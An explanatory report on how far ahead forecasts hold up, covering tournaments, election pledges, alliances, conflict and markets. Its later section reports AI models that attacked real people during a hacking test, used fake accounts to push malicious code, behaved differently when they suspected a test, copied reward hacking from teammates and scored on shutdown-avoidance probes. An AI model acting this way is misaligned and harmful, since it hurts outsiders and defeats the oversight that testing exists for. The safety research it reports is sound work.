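This is because IARPA's organisers left out questions with an obvious answer, while in Tetlock's study the answer to 88% of the nuclear questions was still "no" after 25 years, and many of the countries, such as Sweden, were easy to rule out. Each tournament's score depends on how hard its questions are as well as how far ahead they are set.

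The same thing happens within a single website. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous analyst niplav studied about 48,000 predictions from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, another site for hobbyists, at horizons from a day to ten years. Forecasts on any one question generally became more accurate as its resolution date approached. But when niplav compared different questions, those with longer horizons had slightly more accurate forecasts on PredictionBook, and there was no clear relationship on Metaculus.

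niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guessing. Depending on the site, the curve and the way of grouping the forecasts, the answer ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, many times the age of the universe. Estimates that vary this much are no guide to how far ahead anyone can see.

Analysing only the questions that have already been answered introduces another bias. Suppose a forecasting website opened in 2015 and an analyst downloads its answered questions in 2020. A question such as "Will this government fall by 2035?" will be among them only if the government has already fallen. "Yes" is therefore far too common among long-range questions that were answered early.

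Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, offer much more data. *The knowability of the future* concludes from about a million finished contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years, that the future may be knowable earlier than people assume. Market probabilities closely matched how often the events occurred, even early on, when little information was available. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration is also weak evidence that the future is knowable early, because a market could achieve it at any horizon by always giving the rate at which such events usually happen.

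To measure how quickly accuracy falls as people forecast further ahead, researchers would have to keep the question the same and change only the date of the forecast. They could ask forecasters in 2027, 2032 and 2036 which party will govern each of a hundred countries on 1 January 2037, and compare every answer with a baseline that always predicts the party in power at the time of the forecast. Even Tetlock's long-range study doesn't quite do this, because its questions cover periods of different lengths, and a country has five times as long to test a nuclear bomb in 25 years as in five.

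## The records of states, organisations and markets

Institutions should be easier to forecast than individuals because many of them announce their plans, while few people write down what they will do over the next four years. Parties publish manifestos, states sign treaties, and builders publish budgets and opening dates. How much these announcements help a forecaster depends on how often institutions do what they announced, which researchers have checked in thousands of cases.

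### Promises to voters

In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Thomson, Royed and colleagues checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if a researcher could later establish whether the party had done what it promised, which ruled out promises such as showing respect for families. Parties that went on to govern fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges at least in part. Voters expect worse, and in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises.

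A 2016 manuscript by Thomson and colleagues, based on 54 of these campaigns, gives a more detailed breakdown for governing parties:

| Pledges by governing parties | Number | At least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,547 | 59% |
| To keep things as they are | 755 | 89% |
| To change something | 7,792 | 56% |
| United Kingdom, single-party majorities | 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, single-party minorities | 129 | 87% |
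| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68% |

A forecaster who gave every pledge a 59% chance would have a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. For pledges by British governing parties only, always saying 86% would score 0.12. Most of the useful information is therefore about who else has to agree. Parties governing alone kept more of their pledges than parties in coalitions, even when they lacked a majority in parliament. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party kept more of its pledges than its partners did. Surprisingly, a party was not clearly more likely to fulfil a pledge if it held the relevant ministry.

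"At least partly" fulfilled is a generous standard. A party that promised to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% but cut it only to 17.5% would meet it. Some of these policies would also have happened whoever won. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by opposition parties were at least partly fulfilled. Pledges also cover only the decisions that a party foresaw. A party writing its manifesto in 2019 could hardly have said what it would do about a pandemic the following year.

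### Promises to allies

A treaty of alliance is a more formal promise, and breaking it may damage a state's reputation. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time. In *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) put the figure at 50%.

The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, explains that the higher figure comes from wars between 1816 and 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same approach but continued to 2003, so the record after 1945 must have been much worse to lower the average so much. They found that states honoured only 41% of defence pacts, in which they promise to help an ally under attack.

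Both figures are well above the 23% and 27% that researchers reported in the 1980s. Those early studies counted whether states joined their allies' wars, without checking whether the treaty required it. In 1971, for example, India attacked Pakistan, which belonged with the United States to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. The American commitment under that treaty covered only communist aggression, so staying out did not break it. (The United States had a separate agreement with Pakistan that did apply.)

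Under the newer method, the United States has honoured no alliance commitments since 1945. Storm finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that most American alliances have lasted. The method counts a commitment as honoured only if the state goes to war beside its ally, so it excludes help short of fighting, such as the American military measures during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. It also leaves out every alliance that successfully deterred attack.

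That omission can distort the result badly. Suppose 80 of 100 allies would keep their word, and potential attackers are fairly good at telling which. They attack 5% of the states with reliable allies and 40% of those with unreliable ones. This produces 12 wars, and the ally helps in only four of them. Measured from wars alone, reliability is 33%, when the true figure is 80%. A forecaster predicting what an ally will do in a war that has already started needs the 33% figure, while a government deciding whether to sign a treaty would want something closer to 80%.

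### Promises about cost

In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates made at the time of the decision to build. Nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28%, with 20% for roads, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 45% for railways. Estimates had not improved in 70 years, although people who make honest errors usually learn from them. The researchers concluded that planners were understating costs to get their projects approved.

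Projects also run late. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule.

An outsider can correct for a consistent bias without knowing anything about the project. If railways cost 45% more than planned on average, the forecaster can add 45% to the planned cost. This corrects the average error but not the variation between projects, which for railways had a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. If overruns roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of railways will still fall outside the range of 7% to 83% over budget.

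### Wars that continue and wars that begin

Election promises to leave things unchanged were the most likely to be kept, and conflict forecasters also predict continuity best. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) uses monthly data on battle deaths in about 190 countries. The risk that fighting will restart in a given month is close to 40% just after it stops, about 0.5% after two years of peace, and about 0.2% after ten years. Almost 90% of outbreaks are relapses within two years of the previous conflict.

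Mueller and Rauh trained a model on each country's history of violence and on the topics of more than four million newspaper articles. They tested it month by month from 2005 to 2020, using only information available at the time. The scores below measure how well the model rated months before an outbreak as riskier than months before continued peace. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten peaceful years |
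|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A model that used only data on past violence appeared to perform very well overall, but it did no better than guessing in countries that had been peaceful for a decade. News topics improved the predictions for those countries. Newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism in the month before violence broke out in these countries as they did before peaceful months, and less about trade and the economy.

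Even at 0.79, a government faces a difficult choice because outbreaks are so rare. A system of about that quality might catch 70% of outbreaks and raise a false alarm in 25% of peaceful months. In 100,000 country-months with a 0.2% risk, there would be 200 outbreaks. The system would catch 140 and raise 24,950 false alarms, or about 178 for each correct warning. The problem is a little smaller for full civil wars, because they begin in about 2% of country-years. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* estimates that catching 90% of them would mean issuing about 12 warnings for each correct one. Agencies with little money and attention are unlikely to tolerate that many false alarms.

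VIEWS, a research project that publishes conflict forecasts, has run two competitions to improve on this. In the first, teams had to forecast changes in the number of deaths from October 2020 to March 2021, so they could not do well merely by assuming that every war would go on as before. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War* that models could beat the baseline, and that combining all the entries gave significantly better forecasts than the average entry. Even sophisticated models still failed to predict sudden escalation and de-escalation.

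The second competition asked 13 research institutions for probabilities of different death tolls from July 2024 to June 2025. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, one of the organisers' benchmarks was leading in February 2025, both for whole countries and for smaller areas. This benchmark, called Conflictology, uses an area's recent record as the forecast.

Other work reaches similar conclusions. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) argues that models using only recent outcomes are often the most reliable and suit the sparse data on conflict. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) uses only past patterns of violence, and over 36 months it performed nearly as well as VIEWS' best system, which has hundreds more inputs. It scored 0.93 on the measure in the table above, but its average precision was only 0.27. Average precision is roughly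 the share of a model's warnings that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.

There is no agreed horizon for conflict forecasts. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests its model over six months because it assumes that twelve probably exceeds the limit of reliable prediction. When Mueller and Rauh forecast a year ahead, their model scored 0.96 for all outbreaks and 0.73 for those after ten peaceful years. These scores are for predicting whether violence breaks out at all. Predicting how many people will die in which month is a much more detailed task, and its horizon may well be shorter.

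### Patterns that traders read about

Publishing a regression about a civil war rarely stops the war. Traders, however, read research papers as part of their work, so stock markets are a good place to measure how far a published prediction changes the behaviour it describes.

Economists have found many characteristics of companies that seem to predict which shares will do well next month. To test a characteristic, researchers calculate the return from buying the fifth of shares it predicts will do best and betting against the fifth it predicts will do worst. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, did this for 97 characteristics from 80 studies. In the data the original studies used, these trades would have earned an average of 0.58% a month.

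Returns might fall after publication because the pattern was partly luck. Someone who tries enough characteristics will find some that happened to work in the past, which is a form of overfitting. Returns might also fall because traders learn of a real pattern and buy the favoured shares until they are no longer cheap. McLean and Pontiff used timing to separate these explanations. Any fall due to luck should appear as soon as the original data end, but most traders hear of the pattern only when a journal publishes it, on average 56 months later.

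| Period | Average return, if the original return is 100 |
|---|---|
| Original data | 100 |
| After the data end, before publication | 74 |
| After publication | 42 |

Overfitting can explain at most the fall of 26 points before publication, and it may explain less, because some traders see early drafts and start to act on them. That leaves at least 32 points for the effect of publication. Other evidence fits this account. After publication, people traded the affected shares more and increased their bets against the disfavoured ones relative to the favoured ones. The remaining returns were lower where the shares were easy to trade. Returns did not fall to zero, presumably because the remaining profit eventually becomes too small to justify the cost and risk of pursuing it.

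Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, repeated the exercise with 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. In the other countries, the patterns were about two thirds as strong as in the original American data. If the patterns were luck, they should have been absent there, because the original researchers had mostly not looked in those countries. Jacobs and Müller conclude that most patterns are real, that traders caused the American decline, and that barriers to trading preserved the patterns elsewhere.

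Another test checks whether a pattern also appears in the years before the original data begin. Traders in the 1950s could not have reacted to a paper from the 1990s, so if the pattern is weak in those earlier years too, luck is the more likely explanation. Jacobs and Müller cite a 2018 study by Linnainmaa and Roberts that did this for 36 accounting patterns. Returns, adjusted for market risk, were about 60% lower both before and after the original sample period, which Linnainmaa and Roberts attributed to overfitting. The two results are hard to reconcile, although the studies used different patterns and periods.

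The strongest challenge to McLean and Pontiff comes from patterns that nobody published. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compares published patterns with those found by a computer search of 29,000 accounting ratios. The search picked ratios that seemed to predict returns in the years each published study covered. After those years, the published patterns kept 53% of their original return and the computer's patterns kept 51%. So a pattern can fade about as much without a paper of its own. Publication may still have contributed to both declines, since many of the computer's patterns resembled published ones and traders may have acted on them too.

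Chen and colleagues looked at the strongest themes that a search of data from 1963 to 1980 would have found. On average, the returns to these themes did not shrink between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40% as large as before 1981. If the patterns had been due to luck, their returns would have fallen from 1981. The later fall looks more like the work of traders with cheap data and fast computers, who may not have needed any particular paper to find the patterns. When Chen and colleagues allowed for a general drop after 2004, the average fall at the end of the original data disappeared, except among patterns that economists had explained as a reward for risk. McLean and Pontiff, whose data end in 2013, had found that their publication effect remained after they allowed for general trends.

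*Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much patterns fade, with newer ones fading more. This is equally consistent with overfitting and with investors trading on the patterns. An investor can act on the size of the decline without knowing its cause. In these American studies, a pattern's future return was roughly half what the original data suggested.

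### Ranges for the next 25 years

National economic statistics look more predictable many years ahead, if the forecast is a range instead of a single number. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested six models on long annual records of ten variables in several countries. Simple models gave reasonably calibrated ranges at 10 and 25 years, so a 90% range contained the outcome roughly nine times in ten.

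Which model works depends on whether the variable tends to return to a usual level. If it does, a suitable model assumes that a fixed share of any gap from that level remains after each year. With a share of one half, inflation that is four points above its average should be two points above it next year and one point the year after. By the tenth year the forecast is almost exactly the average. For variables with no usual level, a "random walk" worked reasonably well. It forecasts no change and widens the range each year to allow for new shocks.

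In their 2024 version, Lunsford and West add that no model was well calibrated at 50 years. Even the evidence for 25 years is thinner than the number of countries suggests, because a century contains only four separate 25-year periods, and wars and depressions hit many countries at once.

A range can also be perfectly calibrated but too wide to be useful. Suppose a currency follows a random walk with typical yearly shocks of 10%, and a firm is thinking of building a factory that will lose money if the currency falls below 80% of today's value.

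| Years ahead | 90% range (today = 100) | Chance of being below 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 to 118 | 1% |
| 10 | 59 to 168 | 24% |
| 25 | 44 to 228 | 33% |

The one-year range lies entirely on the safe side of 80, so the firm has little reason to worry about that year. The 25-year range includes both heavy losses and large profits. The firm can use the 33% to decide how much it could afford to lose, or what it would pay for insurance. But the model gives the same range for every currency with shocks of that size, so the firm can't use it to choose which of those countries to build in.

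## Tests of how far artificial agents can be predicted

Someone studying an AI system can run the same history again, whereas economists have only one history of each currency to learn from. A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which stay the same between uses. A tester can therefore put a thousand copies in the same situation and count how often they respond in each way. This measures the irreducible error directly, which with people requires many people facing the same choice. The model also calculates a probability for every possible next word, so the tester can also work out how likely it is to give a forbidden answer that it has never given.

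Copies of a model in the same situation don't all do the same thing, because the software usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities the model computes. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A forecaster who knew the rate was 21% would still have an expected Brier score of 0.17 for a single run. With only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

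In other ways AI systems are harder to predict than people. A developer can replace the model behind a product overnight, and results from the old version may not hold for the new one. Small changes of wording can also greatly change what a system does. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent that refused to "share" messages containing sensitive data but complied when someone asked it to "forward" them. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time, so errors average out much less across a company's thousand copies than across a thousand shops, which makes the copies' combined behaviour harder to predict.

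A stored model would produce the same spread of answers to the same input in ten years as it does today. Time affects its behaviour only through changes in what surrounds it, such as its users, its tools and the other agents it meets. The studies of 2025 and 2026 therefore test how far prediction extends over more uses, more steps or different situations, rather than over time.

### Failures that have not happened yet

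A small test can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well on 1,000 requests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) learns more from the same 1,000 requests by measuring each one's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it would produce the forbidden behaviour on any one try, as well as whether it did. A request that failed to get instructions for making chlorine gas might have had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten-thousand chance of working.

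Much of the danger comes from the few most effective queries, and these become more effective in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C n*^(−*k*)

and they fit the constants *C* and *k* to the ten highest-scoring queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln *Q* by the same fraction. In this invented example the fraction is two thirds:

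| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most effective one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The formula comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume they follow the Gumbel distribution.

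To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results on much larger sets. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and extended it, so it extrapolated from ordinary queries instead of the most effective ones. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

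| Quantity forecast | Typical miss | Typical miss of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most effective query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 300 times |

Forecasts that are wrong by a factor of 50 on average can still be useful, because the quantities range over many orders of magnitude. For the most effective query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it, and the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

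Small chances also add up over many queries, as yearly risks of war do over many years. If each of ten thousand queries has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of working, at least one will probably work, even though no single query looks worrying.

Jones and colleagues then made forecasts for ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those that turn a model into a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts matter most when no instructions in the test have raised that probability above 50%. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 for their forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

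The horizon in these experiments is a fairly small number of queries. A service that receives a billion queries a day would receive 90,000, the size of the largest sets for the first kind of forecast, in about eight seconds, although few of those queries would be about poison gas. The forecasts also depend on later queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new purposes for a model or attackers learn from their failures, and both become more likely as months pass.

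### More steps

Answering a query takes one step, but an AI agent may need hundreds to repair a program or book a trip, and each step depends on the last. If every step has an independent 98% chance of going right, the agent has an 82% chance of completing a ten-step task, 36% for fifty steps and 13% for a hundred.

Wang and colleagues found a less gradual decline in success as tasks grew longer. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, which they lengthened by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Across more than 3,100 recorded runs on over 700 tasks, success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply to a low level. If every subtask carried the same risk of failure, the biggest falls in percentage points would come at the start. The late drop suggests that each added subtask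 becomes riskier as the task grows, although subtasks also differ in how many actions they need. Extrapolating from an agent's results on short tasks would therefore overestimate its success on long ones.

The models broke down after very few extensions on web tasks, and after more on operating-system and database tasks. Both models date from 2025, so these results don't indicate the lengths at which current models would break down.

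An agent's success rate collapses as tasks get longer, and its success is hardest to predict at the lengths where it succeeds about half the time. It is easy to predict that it will fail at a very long task, but this is as unhelpful as predicting that a shop will close within twenty years.

Wang and colleagues report that the kind of failure also changes, with planning and memory mistakes becoming dominant in longer tasks. In one of their illustrations, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on them. The instruction is still in the text the model can read, but it no longer affects the plan. A language model classified most of the failures by type. On 40 records, its labels agreed with a human expert's more closely than two experts' labels agreed with each other, but 40 is a small sample for checking seven types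 of failure in four areas.

If an agent failed in the same way every time, its failures would at least be predictable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is so. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the gap between the model's average behaviour and the right answer, and *variance* is the scatter around that average:

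error = bias² + variance

The paper calls the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that always picks the same wrong answer has a share of 0, and one whose errors are random, with no consistent bias, has a share of 1. The next table shows the calculation for an AI agent that writes the same program many times, with each attempt scored 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails.

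| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

With a single check, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The agent that passes 90% of the time therefore has the highest error-incoherence of the three, yet it is as easy to predict as the one that passes 10% of the time. Variance limits how well a forecaster can predict an agent, and it can be low even when it makes up a large share of the agent's error.

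Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The arithmetic above doesn't explain this result, because models do worse on questions that take longer reasoning, and a lower pass rate on its own would make their errors look more consistent.

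Long reasoning often indicates a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They divided each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were less consistent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only a few of the possible answers, while a longer one can support more. The effect would then come from the questions and appear whichever model answered them. Under either explanation, a forecaster should expect less consistent errors in long attempts, but if the post is right, the inconsistency may not indicate a flaw in the models.

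Larger models did not reliably remove the scatter in errors. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as models grew, while errors on the hardest became slightly less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as very incoherent despite being extremely capable. A reply from the paper's side accepted that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion, proposed the more exact "cross-sample error-consistency", and agreed that some of the writing overstated what follows for superintelligence. RobertM objects less to the result on length, which is the one that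 bears on prediction.

When Hägele and colleagues combined *E* answers to the same science question, variance fell to about 1/*E* of its original size and bias stayed the same. An agent can't average its attempts this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

### Predicting a copy of oneself

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to test how well an AI agent can predict another copy of the same model, which it might do by consulting its own reaction. The two agents face eight coloured balls and have ten rounds to clear the table. In each round, each agent picks a ball without communicating. In the cooperative version they get a ball only if both pick the same one, and in the competitive version only if they pick different ones.

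When each agent had to predict its partner before choosing, it was right more than 90% of the time in the cooperative version, where the agents would have succeeded without predicting, and only about 30% of the time in the competitive one. Random guessing would be right about 26% of the time if the pair spent equally long with eight, six, four and two balls left.

The competitive version resembles Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider, but is milder. Each agent predicts that its partner will take, say, the red ball, and so reaches for the blue one. The partner is a copy, so it reasons the same way and also reaches for the blue one. With random word choice switched off and no instruction to predict, two copies never finished a competitive game, even when one was called the leader and the other the follower. Randomness helps, but if both agents choose independently with the same probabilities,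 the chance that they pick different balls is at most 1 − 1/*K* with *K* balls left, which is 88% at the start and 50% for the last two.

Yuan and colleagues removed the need for agents to predict their partners. They told each agent to work out from the scene how a team should divide the work, and then to take the part that fits its title. Success across all versions of the game rose from 71.1% to 99.6%. The agents became predictable to one another because they followed the same rule, like drivers keeping to one side of the road.

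This game involves predicting a partner only one move ahead. It would be more useful if a model could predict what it would do in a situation that nobody has tried yet, because a developer could then ask it. The direct way to test this is to ask one copy what it would do, put another copy in that situation and score the answers against a baseline. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test by AISI's researchers, who recreated the hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. This is a gap between a model's judgement and its conduct, not necessarily a failure of prediction, because a model could judge that an attack would do harm and also predict correctly that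 it would attack anyway. But anyone who took the stated judgement as a forecast would often have been wrong.

### Models that suspect a test

A forecast has to reach further when it covers more queries or longer tasks. Moving from a test into real use changes the situation, which can make even a forecast one hour ahead wrong. Bellot and colleagues' bounds cover the general case, in which past behaviour may not rule out any future behaviour once the environment changes. An AI model may also detect the test and behave differently, as the driver in Scriven's example did after working out what the insurer must think.

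The hacking exercise shows that a model can behave worse when it suspects that its surroundings are simulated. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had left the internet connection on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model tried to get malicious code into software that outsiders use, and used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve it. In the recreated exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing around it is real.

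More often people worry about the opposite, that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous cheema (2026), examines figures from Anthropic's own report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed records of its behaviour in automated tests, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of the records, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. For three earlier Anthropic models, the shares were between 32% and 36%. The report says little about the direction or size of the changes in behaviour, and cheema argues that readers need to know this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a higher figure, but for a weaker criterion. In AISI's tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2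 considered the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment in 96% of cases.

The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the more a test can understate the danger. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, and only in runs where it has no suspicion. If it is suspicious in 43% of runs, its rate of misbehaviour in the others is 3.5%, so the test understates the danger by a little under half. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, the rate in the others is 50%. This is an extreme case because it assumes that suspicion always prevents misbehaviour, whereas a model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. But the 2% figure can't exclude it. With suspicion in 96% of runs, only 40 of every 1,000 would provide evidence of how the model behaves when it has no suspicion.

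Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when the testers repeated the hacking exercise. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being tested. The results fit both explanations, but the forecasts for real use differ, because the improvement could be relied on there only if it came from training.

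Reading a model's reasoning is one way to tell them apart, and being able to do so is one reason AI systems are easier to study than people. AISI warns that several properties that let people or other AI systems monitor a model are weakening.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent tested alone may also behave differently in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and a total of 20,111 agents, though this total counts agents again in each round (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #4*, 2026). The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automated checks was faulty. They had instructions not to get round the faulty check and could report it instead. They could also see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied its contents. The rows below come from several experiments.

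| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| Cheating that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| A new problem, after an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |

Catching a cheat therefore did not undo the effect of showing it to others. In another experiment Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". Agents may copy honest examples too. Those that saw only honest work cheated far less than those that started with an empty record, although the instructions in those experiments may have differed in other ways.

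Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a forecaster had tested these agents among honest teammates, found that 4% cheated, and assumed that agents did not influence each other, they would have expected about ten cheaters in a network. After Vaid planted one violation, the share of agents that cheated rose over successive rounds from 11% to 30%, or about 77 agents. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread.

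The models differed so much that a forecast based on one could fail completely for another. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty check in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, though this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.5%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them used programming exercises, so they don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a working company.

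Most of these results are about new situations, such as a different record or problem, but the rise in cheating over successive rounds is closer to an effect of time. The models' weights stayed the same, but agents in each round could see more past cheating than those in the round before. A test that stopped after the early rounds would have measured a rate of 11%.

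## Planning when the behaviour of others is uncertain

Firms, governments and AI agents have to plan even when they predict each other badly. A wrong prediction does more harm to a plan that fails as soon as one other party does something unexpected than to one that hardly depends on what anyone else does.

### Long chains of replies

Suppose a shop plans a price war in which each of its moves works only if it has foreseen the rival's last reply. If it predicts each reply with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance that it predicts every reply correctly is 36% over 20 replies and 8% over 50. With 99% accuracy, those chances are 82% and 61%.

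Better prediction helps much more in the price war than in a chaotic system such as pinball. If each reply is predicted with 95% accuracy, the chance of predicting every reply correctly falls to one half after about 14 replies. At 99% accuracy, that takes about 69 replies, so cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the plan about five times as long. In pinball, cutting the initial error to a thousandth adds only 4.3 bounces, because each bounce multiplies that error. In the price war, each reply brings a new chance of error, and a better forecaster reduces that chance every time.

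This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the 5% is the chance that the shop has misjudged what kind of rival it faces, and that a correct judgement would let it predict every reply. The whole chain is then right 95% of the time, however long it is. The calculation also assumes that the fiftieth reply is as easy to predict as the first, which is probably too optimistic. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every language model was correct less often when it had to plan three actions ahead instead of one, even though the actions were its own and not a rival's.

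### Planning again after each reply

The shop can make a new plan after each of its rival's replies. Suppose it wins a round whenever it predicts the reply correctly. A wrong prediction then loses the shop only that round, whereas everything in a fixed plan after the first wrong prediction would be useless.

| Accuracy per reply | Rounds | Average rounds won with a fixed plan | Average rounds won with replanning |
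|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 12.2 | 19 |
| 95% | 50 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| 99% | 20 | 18.0 | 19.8 |
| 99% | 50 | 39.1 | 49.5 |

With a fixed plan and 95% accuracy, the shop would win at most 19 rounds on average, even if the price war never ended. Replanning with 95% accuracy beats a fixed plan with 99% accuracy, so checking what the rival has done can help more than a large improvement in forecasting.

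Many AI planners replan after every step. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one that uses its world model to imagine six steps, takes the first, observes the result and starts again, so it never needs an accurate prediction twenty steps ahead. Looking further ahead let it take more of the future into account, but its prediction errors compounded and each decision took longer. *HaM-World* concludes that planners of this type need accurate predictions over roughly 3 to 12 steps.

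A model that predicts the next step better doesn't always produce better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals, possibly because it led the planner to commit to near-maximal movements. The cause is uncertain because there were only three versions, and they also differed in how much of the past they could use.

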